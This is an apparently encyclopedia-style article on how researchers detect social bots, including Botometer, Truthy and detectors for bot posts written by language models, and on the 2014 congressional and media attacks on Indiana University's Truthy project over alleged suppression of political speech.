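# Political attacks on social bot research and their effect on the study of online manipulation

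## What are social bots, and how do researchers detect them?

Social bots are social media accounts that pass for people but are wholly or partly controlled by software. Detecting them is a branch of computer science that became a political subject in the United States because many such accounts post about politics and federal agencies paid for some of the research. Critics charged in 2014, and again from 2022, that the research helped to suppress lawful speech, which the researchers denied.

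A group at Indiana University has been prominent in the field since 2010, when it launched Truthy, a website that tracked how political messages spread on Twitter (now X). The group later built Botometer, a public program that rates how closely a Twitter account resembles known bots. In *Social Bots* (2023), Yang, Varol and colleagues counted 911 publications on the subject, more than 200 of them from 2020.

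### Bots, astroturf and coordinated accounts

*The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) describes a social bot as an algorithm that posts and interacts with people automatically, "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". Researchers also use the term for harmless automated accounts, such as news feeds and customer-service responders, but the political dispute concerns the deceptive ones. Researchers call an account a cyborg if it mixes automated posts with a person's own.

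In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) identified "fox8", a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to post text from ChatGPT, mostly to promote cryptocurrency websites. The accounts displayed selfies taken from other sites, followed one another in a dense cluster and retweeted one another. Their operators had not filtered out ChatGPT's standard refusals, so some accounts posted sentences containing the phrase "as an ai language model". The phrase alone did not reliably identify bots. Of 100 accounts that the researchers checked by hand, 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. Yang and Menczer therefore narrowed the search to accounts that linked to any of three suspicious websites.

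Astroturfing, named after the brand of artificial grass, means making a centrally run campaign look like spontaneous support from many ordinary people. *Detecting and Tracking Political Abuse in Social Media* (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, 2011) cites an example from a special election in Massachusetts. Nine fake accounts sent 929 tweets in 138 minutes, all linking to a website that smeared one of the candidates. The tweets mentioned users who had already shown an interest in the election, and many of them passed the link on. Within hours, the link was at the top of Google's results for the candidate's name.

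Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a term from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for accounts that act together while hiding who runs them. Under Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, the effort must aim to manipulate public debate, and fake accounts must be central to it. In March 2026, Meta disclosed that it had taken down a network that included 367 Facebook accounts, as Novruz (2026) reported in *Meta removes Iran-linked network targeting Azerbaijan in latest threat report*. Such a campaign is also an influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort by a state, party or firm to shape public debate.

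A campaign can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. Paid staff using invented names can produce astroturf without bots, and a bot can work alone. None of the definitions depends on whether the messages are true, so a bot network can promote an accurate news story or a hoax. False or misleading claims are called misinformation, or disinformation when someone spreads them with intent to deceive.

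### From public posts to a bot score

Some systems for detecting bots examine who is connected to whom, assuming that fake accounts have few links to real users. Ferrara and colleagues cited a Facebook experiment that undermines this assumption, in which over 20% of real users accepted friend requests from anyone and over 60% accepted them from an account with which they shared a contact. Another approach is to pay people to inspect profiles and then use the majority's judgment. This rarely mislabels a real person, but it is expensive on a large platform and exposes users' information to strangers. Most research tools, including Botometer, instead use a program trained on examples.

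*Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) sets out the full procedure for detecting bots. It begins with collecting data through an API (application programming interface), which gives outside programs access to a platform's data. The researchers monitored about a tenth of all public tweets for three months from October 2015 and kept the active English-language accounts, about 14 million. For each account, they collected up to 200 of its latest tweets and up to 100 tweets that mentioned it.

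They then turned each account into a list of 1,150 numbers, or features:

- Profile features include the age of the account, the number of digits in its name and whether it still has the default picture.
- Timing features describe the gaps between consecutive tweets, retweets and mentions.
- Network features describe the web of retweets and mentions around the account, for instance how dense it is.
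- Friend features summarise the accounts with which it exchanges retweets and mentions, such as their popularity and language.
- Language features record things like the share of verbs and nouns and the variety of words.
- Sentiment features estimate the emotional tone of the tweets.

The list is so long because many of the measurements yield eight statistics each, including the mean, standard deviation and skew. A program that posts on a timer, for example, leaves nearly equal gaps between tweets, so the standard deviation of its gaps is smaller than for people, who post more erratically.

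The next step needs accounts already known to be bots or humans. Varol and colleagues started with about 15,000 bots and 16,000 human accounts from a team at Texas A&M University, which had caught its bots by setting up Twitter accounts that posted gibberish no person would want to read and looking at who followed them. Those bots were several years old by 2017. To cover newer ones, Varol and colleagues and four volunteers inspected another 3,000 accounts and marked each as human, bot or undecided. The annotators had examples to go by but no precise rules, because no simple set of rules exists, so many of the labels a detector treats as correct are people's judgments.

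The researchers used the labelled examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts new cases into categories. They used a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree applies a sequence of tests to an account's features, such as whether the account is younger than a certain number of days or retweets more often than a certain rate, and then classifies it as bot or human. The bot score is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot, a number between 0 and 1.

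A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the account is a bot. Yang and colleagues found this misreading so common among Botometer's users that they changed the display to a scale from zero to five. They also added a separate figure that does estimate the probability, using Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{bot} \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid \text{bot})\,P(\text{bot})}{P(S \mid \text{bot})\,P(\text{bot}) + P(S \mid \text{human})\,(1 - P(\text{bot}))}$$

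Here $S$ is the score and $P(\text{bot})$ is the share of bots among all accounts. Botometer set this share at 0.15, the top of the range that Varol and colleagues had estimated for active English-language Twitter accounts (9% to 15%). Suppose a certain score is ten times as common among bots as among people. An account with that score would have a 91% probability of being a bot in a collection that is half bots, but only a 64% probability on a platform where 15% of accounts are bots.

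Later versions of Botometer stopped using a single random forest because human accounts tend to resemble one another, while different types of bots have little in common. Fake followers stand out by the ratio of accounts they follow to accounts that follow them, and old-fashioned spam bots by their use of adjectives. The fourth version runs one classifier for people and one for each type of bot. It uses the result from the classifier with the strongest signal and reports the type along with the score.

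To classify accounts as bots or humans, researchers must still choose a threshold, a score above which an account counts as a bot. A low threshold catches more bots but also wrongly marks more human accounts as bots (false positives). Varol and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on their labelled accounts and kept the one that classified the most accounts correctly. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) reports that published thresholds range from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's five-point scale, and repeats its own analysis at every tenth of a point in that range. Yang and colleagues advise against using a single threshold where possible, and prefer to compare the distributions of scores in different groups of accounts. Scientists disagree about how often detectors misclassify individual accounts.

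### How Truthy classified memes

Truthy, the target of the first political attack, originally classified memes rather than scoring individual accounts. A meme here was a unit of information that passes from user to user, and it could be a hashtag, a web link, a mention of a particular user or the text of a tweet. The project's name came from the comedian Stephen Colbert, who used "truthy" to describe beliefs based on feeling rather than fact.

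The Center for Complex Networks and Systems Research (CNetS) at Indiana University opened the Truthy site shortly before the midterm elections of 2 November 2010. The launch notice, *Truthy tool identifies smear tactics on Twitter*, presented the site as a way to uncover "deceptive tactics and misinformation". Ratkiewicz and colleagues collected about 305 million tweets between 14 September and 27 October. They used a list of political keywords to narrow these to 1.2 million, then kept the 600,000 containing memes that had attracted enough attention.

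For each meme, the system drew a network of the accounts that had spread it. If account B retweeted A, or A mentioned B, the system drew an arrow from A to B, and each repetition increased the arrow's weight. It computed 31 features from this network, an estimate of the tweets' tone, and the number of visitors who had clicked a "truthy" button on the site. The features included the size of the network, the average number of connections per account, and the number of "injection points", which were tweets that introduced the meme afresh rather than retweeting it.

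The training examples were 366 memes that the researchers and some volunteers had labelled by hand, 61 as truthy and 305 as legitimate. Reviewers were to mark a meme as truthy if many of the accounts spreading it seemed to do so in misleading ways, for example if they looked like robots or sock puppets (false identities that one person operates) or retweeted only each other. The accuracy of the message was not a criterion.

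The average weight of the arrows was the most informative feature. When a topic catches on by itself, most pairs of users exchange it once or twice, whereas accounts under common control pass it back and forth. In one published example, a single user posted identical tweets from two accounts, more than 41,000 in all, under a hashtag popular with conservatives.

The paper's reported accuracy of above 96% deserves some caution, because the researchers reached it after repeating the scarce truthy examples to balance the two classes, and copies of one meme may have landed in both the training and test data. Without that step, the accuracy was 92.6%, and the classifier missed 16 of the 61 truthy memes. Labeling every meme legitimate would have been 83% accurate. Ratkiewicz and colleagues acknowledged that the method also had to catch a campaign early, because once a campaign wins real attention,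 its network looks like that of any other popular topic.

Work on single accounts followed. In 2014 the Indiana group released Bot or Not?, the forerunner of Botometer, which Ferrara and colleagues described as the first Twitter bot detector with a public web page.

### Bots that write with language models

Two changes have since weakened the older methods. Twitter ended free API access in 2023, which halted many research projects and made behavioural and network features hard to obtain. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can now write fluent text in a distinct style for every fake account. Influence operations have adopted the technology, and Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) devotes a section to AI-enabled operations.

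In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tried to detect bots from their messages alone, because text is the only thing a bot cannot withhold. Earlier detectors had mostly trained on human posts that a language model had rephrased. The researchers instead took an adversarial approach, in which they created bot content as an operator would and then trained detectors on it.

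The researchers took 73,521 real messages by 6,326 users from 36 Reddit and Telegram channels in 17 languages. For each user, a language model read up to ten past conversations and wrote a short persona with the user's languages, likes and dislikes. A second model received the persona and a discussion the user had joined, and wrote a reply the user might have written, about as long as the real one. The researchers removed giveaways such as curly quotation marks and long dashes unless the user habitually typed them. They used two models of different sizes to write the replies, each with and without the five most similar discussions from the user's past, and produced 263,594 pairs of a real message and an imitation.

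The standard measure of a detector is its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen machine-written text higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On messages by users who were not in the training data, the best detector reached 0.969. The harder test used accounts from the fox8 network and an equal number of human accounts, none of which were in the training data. On single messages from these accounts, existing detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.62, and the new ones scored about 0.72.

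Results were far better for whole accounts than for single messages, because one short post contains little evidence about its author and many posts together contain more. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all of an account's messages, their best detector reached 0.989, compared with 0.861 for the best existing detector. Twenty messages per account were enough to reach about 0.97.

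The fox8 accounts are a fairly easy test, though. Yang and Menczer collected them in 2023, when language models wrote less convincingly. The accounts all belong to one network, which was found because some of them had exposed themselves. In Trokhymovych and colleagues' own data, text was harder to catch when it came from the larger of the two generating models, or when the model could draw on a user's past discussions. The detectors did much worse in Chinese than in the other languages. The researchers conclude that detectors will need regular retraining on the output of the newest models. They also state that nobody should use theirs to ban accounts automatically, since it can mistake real people for bots, and that a person should review any penalty.

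### Studying, publishing, flagging and suspending

That warning touches on the difference between studying accounts and acting against them, which the political dispute often blurs. Researchers study accounts by collecting and analysing their public posts. Varol and colleagues computed scores for 14 million accounts, but the scores by themselves did not affect the accounts' owners.

Publishing research can label someone publicly, and a wrong label can hurt that person's reputation even if the platform never acts on it. Ratkiewicz and colleagues named several accounts in their paper, and Varol and colleagues released the user IDs and labels of the accounts their annotators had judged.

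Flagging means reporting a post or an account to the platform, which then decides what to do. Companies also flag accounts to one another. In one case described in Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), Google analysts shared information about part of a network, and Meta investigated it and removed the accounts. Only the platform can suspend an account. Suspension is a form of content moderation, as are decisions to remove, label or demote posts, and it need not depend on whether the account is automated. Under the policy in Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019), the company removes genuine accounts as well as fake ones if they take a direct part in certain deceptive campaigns.

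Truthy's findings sometimes led Twitter to remove accounts. Ratkiewicz and colleagues reported that Twitter suspended many of the accounts in their examples after the press covered some of the cases, and that it shut down two more bot networks after Truthy detected them. They also called the early "identification and termination" of accounts behind astroturf critical. Three years later, CNetS's *The Truth about Truthy* (2014) listed "a mechanism to terminate any social media accounts" among the things Truthy had never been. The two statements are compatible because Truthy had no power over accounts, but the researchers plainly wanted platforms to act on findings like theirs.

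The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. It does not bind a private researcher who calls an account a bot, or a company that suspends one. It does apply to Indiana University, which is a state institution, but analysing public posts does not in itself stop anyone from speaking. Officials may try to persuade a private company, but they may not use threats to make it do what they could not lawfully order. The Supreme Court ruled this way in 1963, in Bantam Books v. Sullivan, against a Rhode Island commission that had pressured book distributors to drop certain titles. Courts have to decide case by case whether pressure from officials amounts to coercion.

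Government funding is harder to classify. A research grant does not ordinarily make the recipient part of the government. Critics reply that an agency can fund tools that identify unwelcome speech and leave the removal to platforms, achieving a result it could not have ordered. Defenders answer that the grant pays for research, which platforms remain free to ignore. Researchers also have rights, since a published paper is speech, and officials who punish scholars for their findings may themselves violate the First Amendment. Such punishment can also have a chilling effect, in which others give up lawful speech or research for fear of penalties, costs or harassment.

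## What happened to the Truthy project in 2014?

Between August and November 2014, a conservative news site, Fox News, a federal commissioner and senior Republicans in Congress accused Truthy of using public money to police political speech. The project was four years old, and the national press had mostly covered it favourably. The accusation centred on a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities.

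### The grant and its abstract

NSF chooses projects by merit review, in which outside scientists judge the proposals. A spokesperson told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that at least three independent reviewers read nearly every proposal, and that NSF receives about 50,000 proposals a year and funds about 11,000. Applicants must explain the scientific merit of the work and its "broader impacts", meaning its possible benefits to society.

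The Truthy grant, worth $919,917, began on 1 July 2011. Most of its public abstract, reproduced in the research awards database Grantome (2011), concerns the mathematics of how information spreads. The researchers wanted to know why some ideas go viral "while others are quickly forgotten". They planned to use large collections of public posts to test rival explanations, including users' interests, the competition for their attention and the age of the information.

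The abstract also listed benefits of the project, including plans to share the team's data and software and build a public web service for monitoring "trends, bursts, and suspicious memes". This service could reduce the spread of "false and misleading ideas", "detect hate speech and subversive propaganda" and help to preserve open debate. Critics quoted that sentence repeatedly in 2014. Filippo Menczer, the Indiana computer scientist who led the project, said it came from the broader-impacts part of the proposal, where NSF had asked the team to speculate about uses.

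### August: from a news site to Fox News

The controversy began on 25 August 2014, when the Washington Free Beacon published Elizabeth Harrington's article *Feds Creating Database to Track ‘Hate Speech’ on Twitter*. It quoted the abstract and the Truthy website, which promised to detect "political smears, astroturfing, misinformation, and other social pollution". It also reported that Menczer's personal web page linked to progressive groups he supported, including MoveOn.org, Greenpeace and Organizing for Action, which backed President Obama. The quotations and links were real, but the headline's claim that the federal government was building a database of hate speech went beyond them.

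Fox News picked up the story the next day. Megyn Kelly spent four minutes of her evening programme on it and imagined "some bureaucrat deciding whether you are being hateful". On 28 August the morning show Fox & Friends ran a second segment, in which the legal analyst Peter Johnson Jr. invoked Joseph McCarthy and George Orwell's *1984*. Physics Today's *Media furor confronts NSF-funded study of social-media dynamics* (2014) recounts that Johnson also objected specifically to Truthy's partisanship ratings, which put hashtags such as #foxnews and #patriots on the far right but #democrats in the centre.

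The Columbia Journalism Review's *How misinformation goes viral* (2014) traced how the story had spread a week later. The two Fox programmes had reached an estimated 3.5 million viewers. Readers had shared the original article about 14,000 times on Twitter and Facebook, and a copy on Fox's website another 17,000 times. The magazine noted that the abstract had been public since 2011 and that none of the coverage had explained the project's scope or its more than 30 published papers.

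Menczer told the magazine that it was the first news outlet to speak to him. "We were completely blindsided," he said. "We are not tracking people. We don't have a database." His denial about the database caused him trouble later, when the Free Beacon found a book chapter in which he and his colleagues described entering 600,000 tweets "in our database for analysis". By then his group had made plans to study how the Free Beacon's story had spread as a meme.

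The researchers had put up their rebuttal page, *The Truth about Truthy*, by 28 August. On it, CNetS, the Indiana research centre, explained that the project looked for patterns in how messages spread, whatever their content. It compared this to spam detection, where an email that goes to a million addresses at once is probably spam, even if no program can tell whether its contents are true. The centre also noted that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies' research arm funded similar work, and that hundreds of researchers were doing it. The page, which the centre kept adding to until late November, is the fullest dated record of the affair from the researchers' side.

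### October: Pai's article and the announcement of an inquiry

Coverage had died down by mid-October, when Ajit Pai revived the story. Pai was one of two Republicans on the five-member Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications and has no authority over NSF. He published his article on the Washington Post's website on 17 October, and the Japanese research institute NICT reproduced it in full in its *北米連携センター定期報告* (2014).

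Pai mainly argued that the government has no business acting as "an arbiter of what is false, misleading or a political smear", and so should not pay others to do it. The Truthy website worried him because it tracked accounts that used hashtags such as #teaparty and #dems, estimated users' partisanship and invited visitors to say whether accounts such as the Drudge Report were "truthy" or "spamming". He saw a hint of the team's motives in a 2012 paper that described a dense and very active community of "right-leaning users" on Twitter. He also compared Truthy to a study of newsrooms that his agency had planned and then dropped after protests from across the political spectrum.

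Part of this argument holds up even if the researchers were neutral and nobody lost an account, because a citizen can still object to the state paying anyone to sort political messages into honest and dishonest ones. *Government Sponsors Truthy Study of Twitter* (2014), a commentary of 21 October, made only this objection, arguing that the "sole issue" was whether the government should fund Truthy, however worthwhile the work might be.

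Menczer and his colleague Alessandro Flammini replied in an interview with the political scientist Henry Farrell, which the Washington Post published on 22 October and Good Authority now hosts. They said that they "completely agree" with Pai that the government should not be an arbiter of truth. They argued that their work did not give the government that role, because university researchers carried it out, published everything and studied millions of public tweets in aggregate, much as an economist studies transactions. They added that ignoring abuse was not the best way to protect free speech, since bots had reportedly been used to disrupt protesters' conversations in Iran and Russia.

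Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican, chaired the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees NSF. On 21 October he announced that the committee was investigating how Truthy had won its grant. He called the grant "worse than a simple misuse of public funds" and objected to spending public money on what he saw as an effort to limit free speech on social media. The House Science Committee (2014) published his statement with links to Pai's article, the Fox segment and the Free Beacon's story. The release presented the detection of "subversive propaganda" as the project's goal, although the abstract had mentioned it at the end as a speculative benefit.

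Two days later the House majority leader, Kevin McCarthy, joined in with a blog post titled "#KillingFreeSpeech". He promised that the science committee would examine Truthy and other "questionable" projects in the coming months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority Leader Kevin McCarthy speaks out against ‘Truthy’ Twitter study*. In a reply quoted in the same article, Indiana University denied that the researchers were tracking political speech "on behalf of the federal government or any other entity" and said that it "stands behind this work".

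The researchers did not object to scrutiny itself, and Flammini told FedScoop that "a lot of gross misconceptions" would disappear if the committee looked carefully at the work. Johan Bollen, another investigator on the project, said in WFYI's *U.S. House Committee Investigating Indiana University Social Media Study* (2014) that using the results to interact with people online would have counted as an experiment on them, and that the team would not have received approval for the grant if it had proposed this.

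### Smith's wider review of NSF grants

Truthy was a late addition to a dispute that Smith had begun 18 months earlier. The Society for Neuroscience (SfN, 2013) reported that he asked NSF for the confidential scientific reviews of five grants on 25 April 2013, and that NSF refused on 15 May, offering instead to brief the committee on how it selects projects. Smith waited until NSF had a new director, France Córdova, and tried again. He asked for all official documents on 20 projects in April 2014 and on 30 more in September.

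Those three requests add up to 55 grants if none overlapped. Scientific American's *Feud Erupts over U.S. Congress Inquiry into Research Value* reports that Smith's office put the total at about 50 and the universities' association at about 60. Most were in the social sciences or education. The science journalist Lucibella found that only nine came from geosciences, engineering and computer science combined, and none from mathematics and the physical sciences. Truthy, a computer science project, was therefore unusual among Smith's targets. Smith also accused it of harming free speech, whereas he had mostly called the others a waste of money.

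Córdova and the committee eventually agreed that the committee's staff could read the files at NSF's headquarters, with the reviewers' names blacked out, but that nobody could make copies (*House Science Committee continues unusual review of NSF grants*, Physics Today, 2014). In *Should the Government Fund Only Science in the "National Interest"?*, Kintisch (2014) described two congressional aides who had been working since August in a spare office on the 12th floor of the building in Arlington, Virginia. Smith would not tell Kintisch why the committee had picked those grants from the roughly 12,000 projects NSF supports in a year.

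On 27 August, two days after the first Free Beacon story, Smith wrote to Córdova that the review was "5% complete" and would last at least another 12 months. In the letter, which AIP's *Controversy Over NSF Grants Continues* (2014) quotes, he cited court decisions on Congress's broad power to obtain information, including confidential information. He said the purpose of oversight was to limit "the government's waste and misuse of taxpayer dollars", and gave musicals about climate change and a video game about prom night as examples. He said the inquiry would continue until NSF agreed "to only award grants that are in the national interest".

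Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, the committee's senior Democrat, did not dispute Congress's legal right to the documents. But she wrote to Smith on 30 September that his staff had found no evidence of misconduct and that he had given no convincing reason for wanting the documents. She called the investigation "a fishing expedition, pure and simple". She also cited a press report that she said contained information found only in the confidential files. Smith answered that the committee had not published any reviewer's name or endangered the integrity of the review process.

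The inquiry also served a legislative aim. In May 2014, Smith's committee had passed the FIRST Act, which would have cut NSF's social science research by 40% and required NSF to explain in writing how each grant served the national interest. NSF's governing board opposed the requirement, fearing that it would discourage unconventional proposals. The Chronicle of Higher Education (2014) noted in October that the Senate's Democratic majority had blocked most of Smith's efforts, and that he might do better if Republicans won the chamber in November, which they did.

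### November: the societies' letter and Smith's demand for records

On 4 November, the day of those elections, the heads of five computing organisations wrote to Smith and Johnson in Truthy's defence. The organisations were the Computing Research Association, the Association for Computing Machinery, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics and USENIX. The Computing Research Association's *Computing Community Weighs in on “Truthy” Controversy* (2014) prints the letter. In it, the signatories commend Smith's long support for computer science and ask him to consult experts and not to rely on "media mischaracterizations".

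The letter argued that the research could help people learn where a message came from, avoid malware and recognise bots, and help the authorities understand how frauds spread. It denied that Truthy's tools could make political judgments or control anything on Twitter. It also said that the work "simply visualizes the patterns of flow" of public information. That description left out the classifier for deceptive memes.

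In InformationWeek's *Truthy Project Not Orwellian, IT Groups Tell Congress*, J Strother Moore, chair of the Computing Research Association and one of the signatories, acknowledged that some of the confusion came from the abstract's sentence about hate speech and propaganda, which was "wrong if taken literally". Peter Harsha, the association's director of government affairs, said that researchers had disliked the media coverage all along, but that the societies organised a defence only in November, after Smith made his statement, because his committee had jurisdiction over NSF.

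Despite the letter, Smith wrote to Córdova on 10 November to ask how NSF had come to approve the grant. The Washington Free Beacon quoted his demand for "every internal and external e-mail", along with every letter, note, text message and other document that NSF had sent or received about Truthy since 2011. He had used nearly identical wording in May 2014 to request records on other grants.

Smith now made a more serious charge than in October, saying that the project had "targeted conservative political comments", as the House Science Committee (2014) announced the same day. He added that several accounts highlighted by Truthy had later disappeared, "whether by amazing coincidence or on purpose", and that this had silenced their owners. His evidence was the chapter by Menczer and colleagues in the 2012 book *The Death of the Internet*. The chapter reported that Twitter had suspended many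 of the accounts in Truthy's examples, including the pair behind the 41,000 identical tweets. Another suspended account had posted more than 10,000 times in four months in support of the Republican leader John Boehner, while a partner account retweeted every post. The data for these examples came from the 2010 election campaign, before the grant began.

CNetS replied that the allegations were false and that its publications, including the one Smith quoted, showed this. The Association of American Universities, which represents more than 60 leading research universities, also offered support and was concerned about the whole review. Its *AAU Statement on National Science Foundation Grant Inquiries* (2014), also dated 10 November, accepted that Congress has a duty to oversee NSF. It objected that the committee had chosen grants largely by their titles and had asked for the names and comments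 of reviewers, who had been promised confidentiality. More broadly, the association feared that NSF would come under pressure to fund only "safe" research and that reviewers would begin to reject good proposals that sounded odd.

Smith answered that he was not seeking the reviewers' names and had readily agreed to have them blacked out. He said taxpayers were "entitled — legally and morally — to know how their money is spent". The Association of American Universities' *AAU Response to House Science Committee Chairman Smith on AAU Board Statement* pointed to the May 2014 request for "all peer reviews" and documents "of any kind", which would have included the names. Smith's early requests were as sweeping as the association said, and the committee accepted redaction only after months of negotiation, but by November its staff were reading files without names.

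The last formal reply to Smith's accusations against Truthy came from two members of Congress. CNetS's timeline records that Johnson and Zoe Lofgren, another Democrat on the committee, wrote to him on 25 November.

### Private emails and hostile messages

The Washington Free Beacon used a public records request to obtain the university's emails about the affair, and by mid-January 2015 it had published extracts in *Indiana University Monitored ‘Hate Tweets’ in Aftermath of Truthy Scandal*. The "monitoring" in the headline began on 26 August 2014, when a social media strategist warned colleagues of a "tweet storm" that included some "hate tweets". When asked for examples, a colleague sent a screenshot that mostly contained posts by one man, who had called the university fascist. The staff were inclined to ignore him, but Mark Land, the head of media relations, told them to "keep monitoring"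 because more credible people might raise the same issue.

The emails do show contempt for the university's critics. Land called Harrington a "faux journalist" and decided to stop answering the Free Beacon's questions. The dean of the informatics school joked that Truthy might need a "faux journalist detector app". Another official expected a planned meeting between the researchers and Pai to be "quite entertaining".

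On 22 October Doug Wasitis, who handled the university's relations with the federal government, wrote that he was "concerned about efforts to rescind the remaining funds". He also saw a problem with the university's 2010 press release, which said that Menczer got the idea for Truthy from a talk about the nine fake accounts in the Massachusetts election, and identified the group behind them as the conservative American Future Fund. Wasitis thought the release implied that the group had run a dirty campaign, and that the name Truthy, which recalled a liberal comedian, did not help. Land was more relaxed, and wrote that the critics on the committee seemed to be realising that they "may have over-reached a bit", and that the university was getting a lot of support from academics and NSF.

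Members of the public wrote to the project, and the team archived a selection of their messages from August 2014 to January 2015 in Indiana University's *Sample of messages to Twitter account @TruthyAtIndiana* (2015). Many compare the researchers to Nazis, the Gestapo or the Stasi, and many are obscene. In one, the sender urged Yahoo's research laboratory to fire Menczer. In another, the sender greeted Karissa McKelvey, who had written papers with Menczer, and hoped that Congress would shut the project down "for good". The messages cluster in the days after the Fox segments, Pai's article and Smith's letter, which suggests that the coverage prompted them.

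The researchers chose these messages to illustrate what they called a campaign of "lies and hate", so the collection cannot show what the typical critic was like. Some of the messages make ordinary arguments. One user wrote that the team must have known that federal money for tracking hate speech "would raise red flags". Another, who claimed to be a scientist, objected to the "subjective, politicized nature of the data" and thought a private foundation should have paid.

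### What became of the grant, the inquiry and the website

The grant remained in place after the autumn of 2014 and probably ran past its original end date. In August 2014 the Free Beacon reported that the funding was expected to end on 30 June 2015. Grantome's copy of the award lists the same total, $919,917, but an end date of 30 June 2016. NSF most likely gave the team an extra year to spend the money. These records don't show whether the team spent all of it, but the later end date and unchanged total make it unlikely that NSF cut the grant in response to the controversy.

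In his letter of 10 November, Smith requested records but presented no findings. He did not name a rule that NSF or the researchers had broken, either in his October statement or in the letter as the committee summarised it.

Smith's wider campaign coincided with a change at NSF. In January 2015 Córdova's office told universities in *New steps to enhance transparency and accountability* (2015) that the agency was making its award abstracts clearer, under a policy guide in force since 26 December. The American Physical Society reported that Smith told a hearing in February that the new policy "parallels a significant provision" of his FIRST Act. Córdova said at the same hearing that it was very important for the public to understand the country's investment in science. Smith had been pressing NSF over its choice of grants since 2013, so Truthy alone cannot explain the change, although the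 case had shown that one loosely worded sentence in an abstract could cause a lot of trouble.

The website changed during the dispute. Until at least 14 October, it had a "Political Topics" section with statistics on popular hashtags. The section's page on #tcot, short for "Top Conservatives on Twitter", listed hundreds of users, with estimates of their partisanship and the tone of their tweets, and invited visitors to give their opinion of any of them. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Truthy Removes Part of Website That Monitored Conservative Hashtags*, the section disappeared around the time Pai's article linked to it, as did a line asking visitors to click the "truthy" button when they saw a suspicious meme. Menczer put his personal page, with its links to progressive groups, behind a password.

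Menczer said that the team updated the site "from time to time" and had removed old demonstrations based on public tweets from around 2010. He said the site had included #tcot as an example of normal political conversation, and that asking visitors to report spam had proved unreliable. Land insisted that the timing was "purely coincidental", because the redesign had taken most of a year. A long redesign is plausible for a site that students maintained in their spare time, but it does not explain why the new version appeared that week. Menczer also said that the project was "no longer focusing on" news, politics and social movements. He did not say when or why the focus had shifted, which would help show whether the team was censoring itself.

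On 21 November the team merged its two websites, one for the research and one for demonstrations, and openly connected the change to the controversy. Questions from the public had led it to think that having two sites was causing confusion. The new site brought together the project's publications, data and demonstrations.

In 2016 the project changed its name to Observatory on Social Media, dropping the reference to Colbert that had bothered university officials. McKelvey and Menczer had already described Truthy as "a social media observatory" in *Design and Prototyping of a Social Media Observatory* in 2013, before the attacks.

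## Did Truthy suppress speech or favour one party?

Smith and other critics accused Truthy of getting accounts suspended, singling out conservatives, keeping a database of political speech and setting standards for such speech, all with government money. Most of the evidence on these accusations is in the project's own publications, mainly the 2011 conference paper by Ratkiewicz and colleagues and the chapter by Menczer and colleagues in *The Death of the Internet*. Both use the same tweets from the 2010 election campaign.

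### Who suspended the accounts?

The clearest case is a pair of accounts, @PeaceKaren_25 and @HopeMarie_25, that promoted John Boehner and other Republicans. @PeaceKaren_25 did not disclose its owner, and @HopeMarie_25 wrote nothing original. For a time, the pair's tweets appeared on the first page of Google results for "gopleader".

Twitter had suspended both accounts by November 2010, when *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, 2010) first described them. Discover's *Follow the “Truthy” Tweets to Find Twitter’s Political Spammers* covered the suspension of @PeaceKaren_25 within about a week and called the account "a political puppet". Twitter had its own grounds to act because, as Science News noted, its policies prohibited astroturfing.

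It is less certain that Twitter suspended a health insurance broker's two accounts, which posted identical tweets under the #ampat hashtag, short for "American Patriots". The Washington Free Beacon reported that Truthy "was able to suspend" his account, but that claim does not appear in the passages it quoted from the chapter, and the @PeaceKaren_25 pair are the only accounts named as suspended in the 2011 paper. The researchers objected that the double posting made the hashtag look more popular than it was. Still, the broker was a real person whose name was recognisable in both accounts. His case supports the critics more than any other published example, because it shows how easily a tool for detecting faked popular support can flag an enthusiastic citizen.

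Smith hinted that the suspensions were deliberate, whereas the 2011 paper linked them to press coverage of the cases. The chapter connects them more directly to Truthy, describing the project's discoveries as "resulting in many of the accounts involved being suspended by Twitter". Truthy therefore probably contributed to the suspensions, at least through publicity, but Twitter made the decisions. The 2011 paper mentions no request that Twitter remove an account.

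Whoever ran @PeaceKaren_25 lost a way to speak, although anyone could still post the same messages for the same candidates. The government could not have closed the account merely because it was anonymous, because the Supreme Court upheld the right to hand out anonymous campaign leaflets in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995). Twitter, as a private company, was free to set stricter rules.

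### Did the project single out conservatives?

The collection of tweets covered both parties. Ratkiewicz and colleagues used about 2,500 keywords, including the names and Twitter accounts of all candidates for federal office. They added the 100 hashtags that appeared most often alongside #tcot and #p2, the leading conservative and liberal tags. Even The Daily Signal, in its hostile article *Government Spends $1 Million to Study ‘Subversive Propaganda’ Online*, noted that the project also followed #p2.

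The classifier had no feature for party or opinion. One meme the researchers displayed as legitimate was a joke at President Obama's expense, that "getting rid of income" was one way to get rid of income tax. CNetS later described the algorithms as "entirely oblivious" to partisanship, which is slightly too strong because the features included the mood of the tweets and the identity of the best-connected accounts, either of which could hint at a meme's politics. Neither was among the ten most informative features, which all described the shape of the network.

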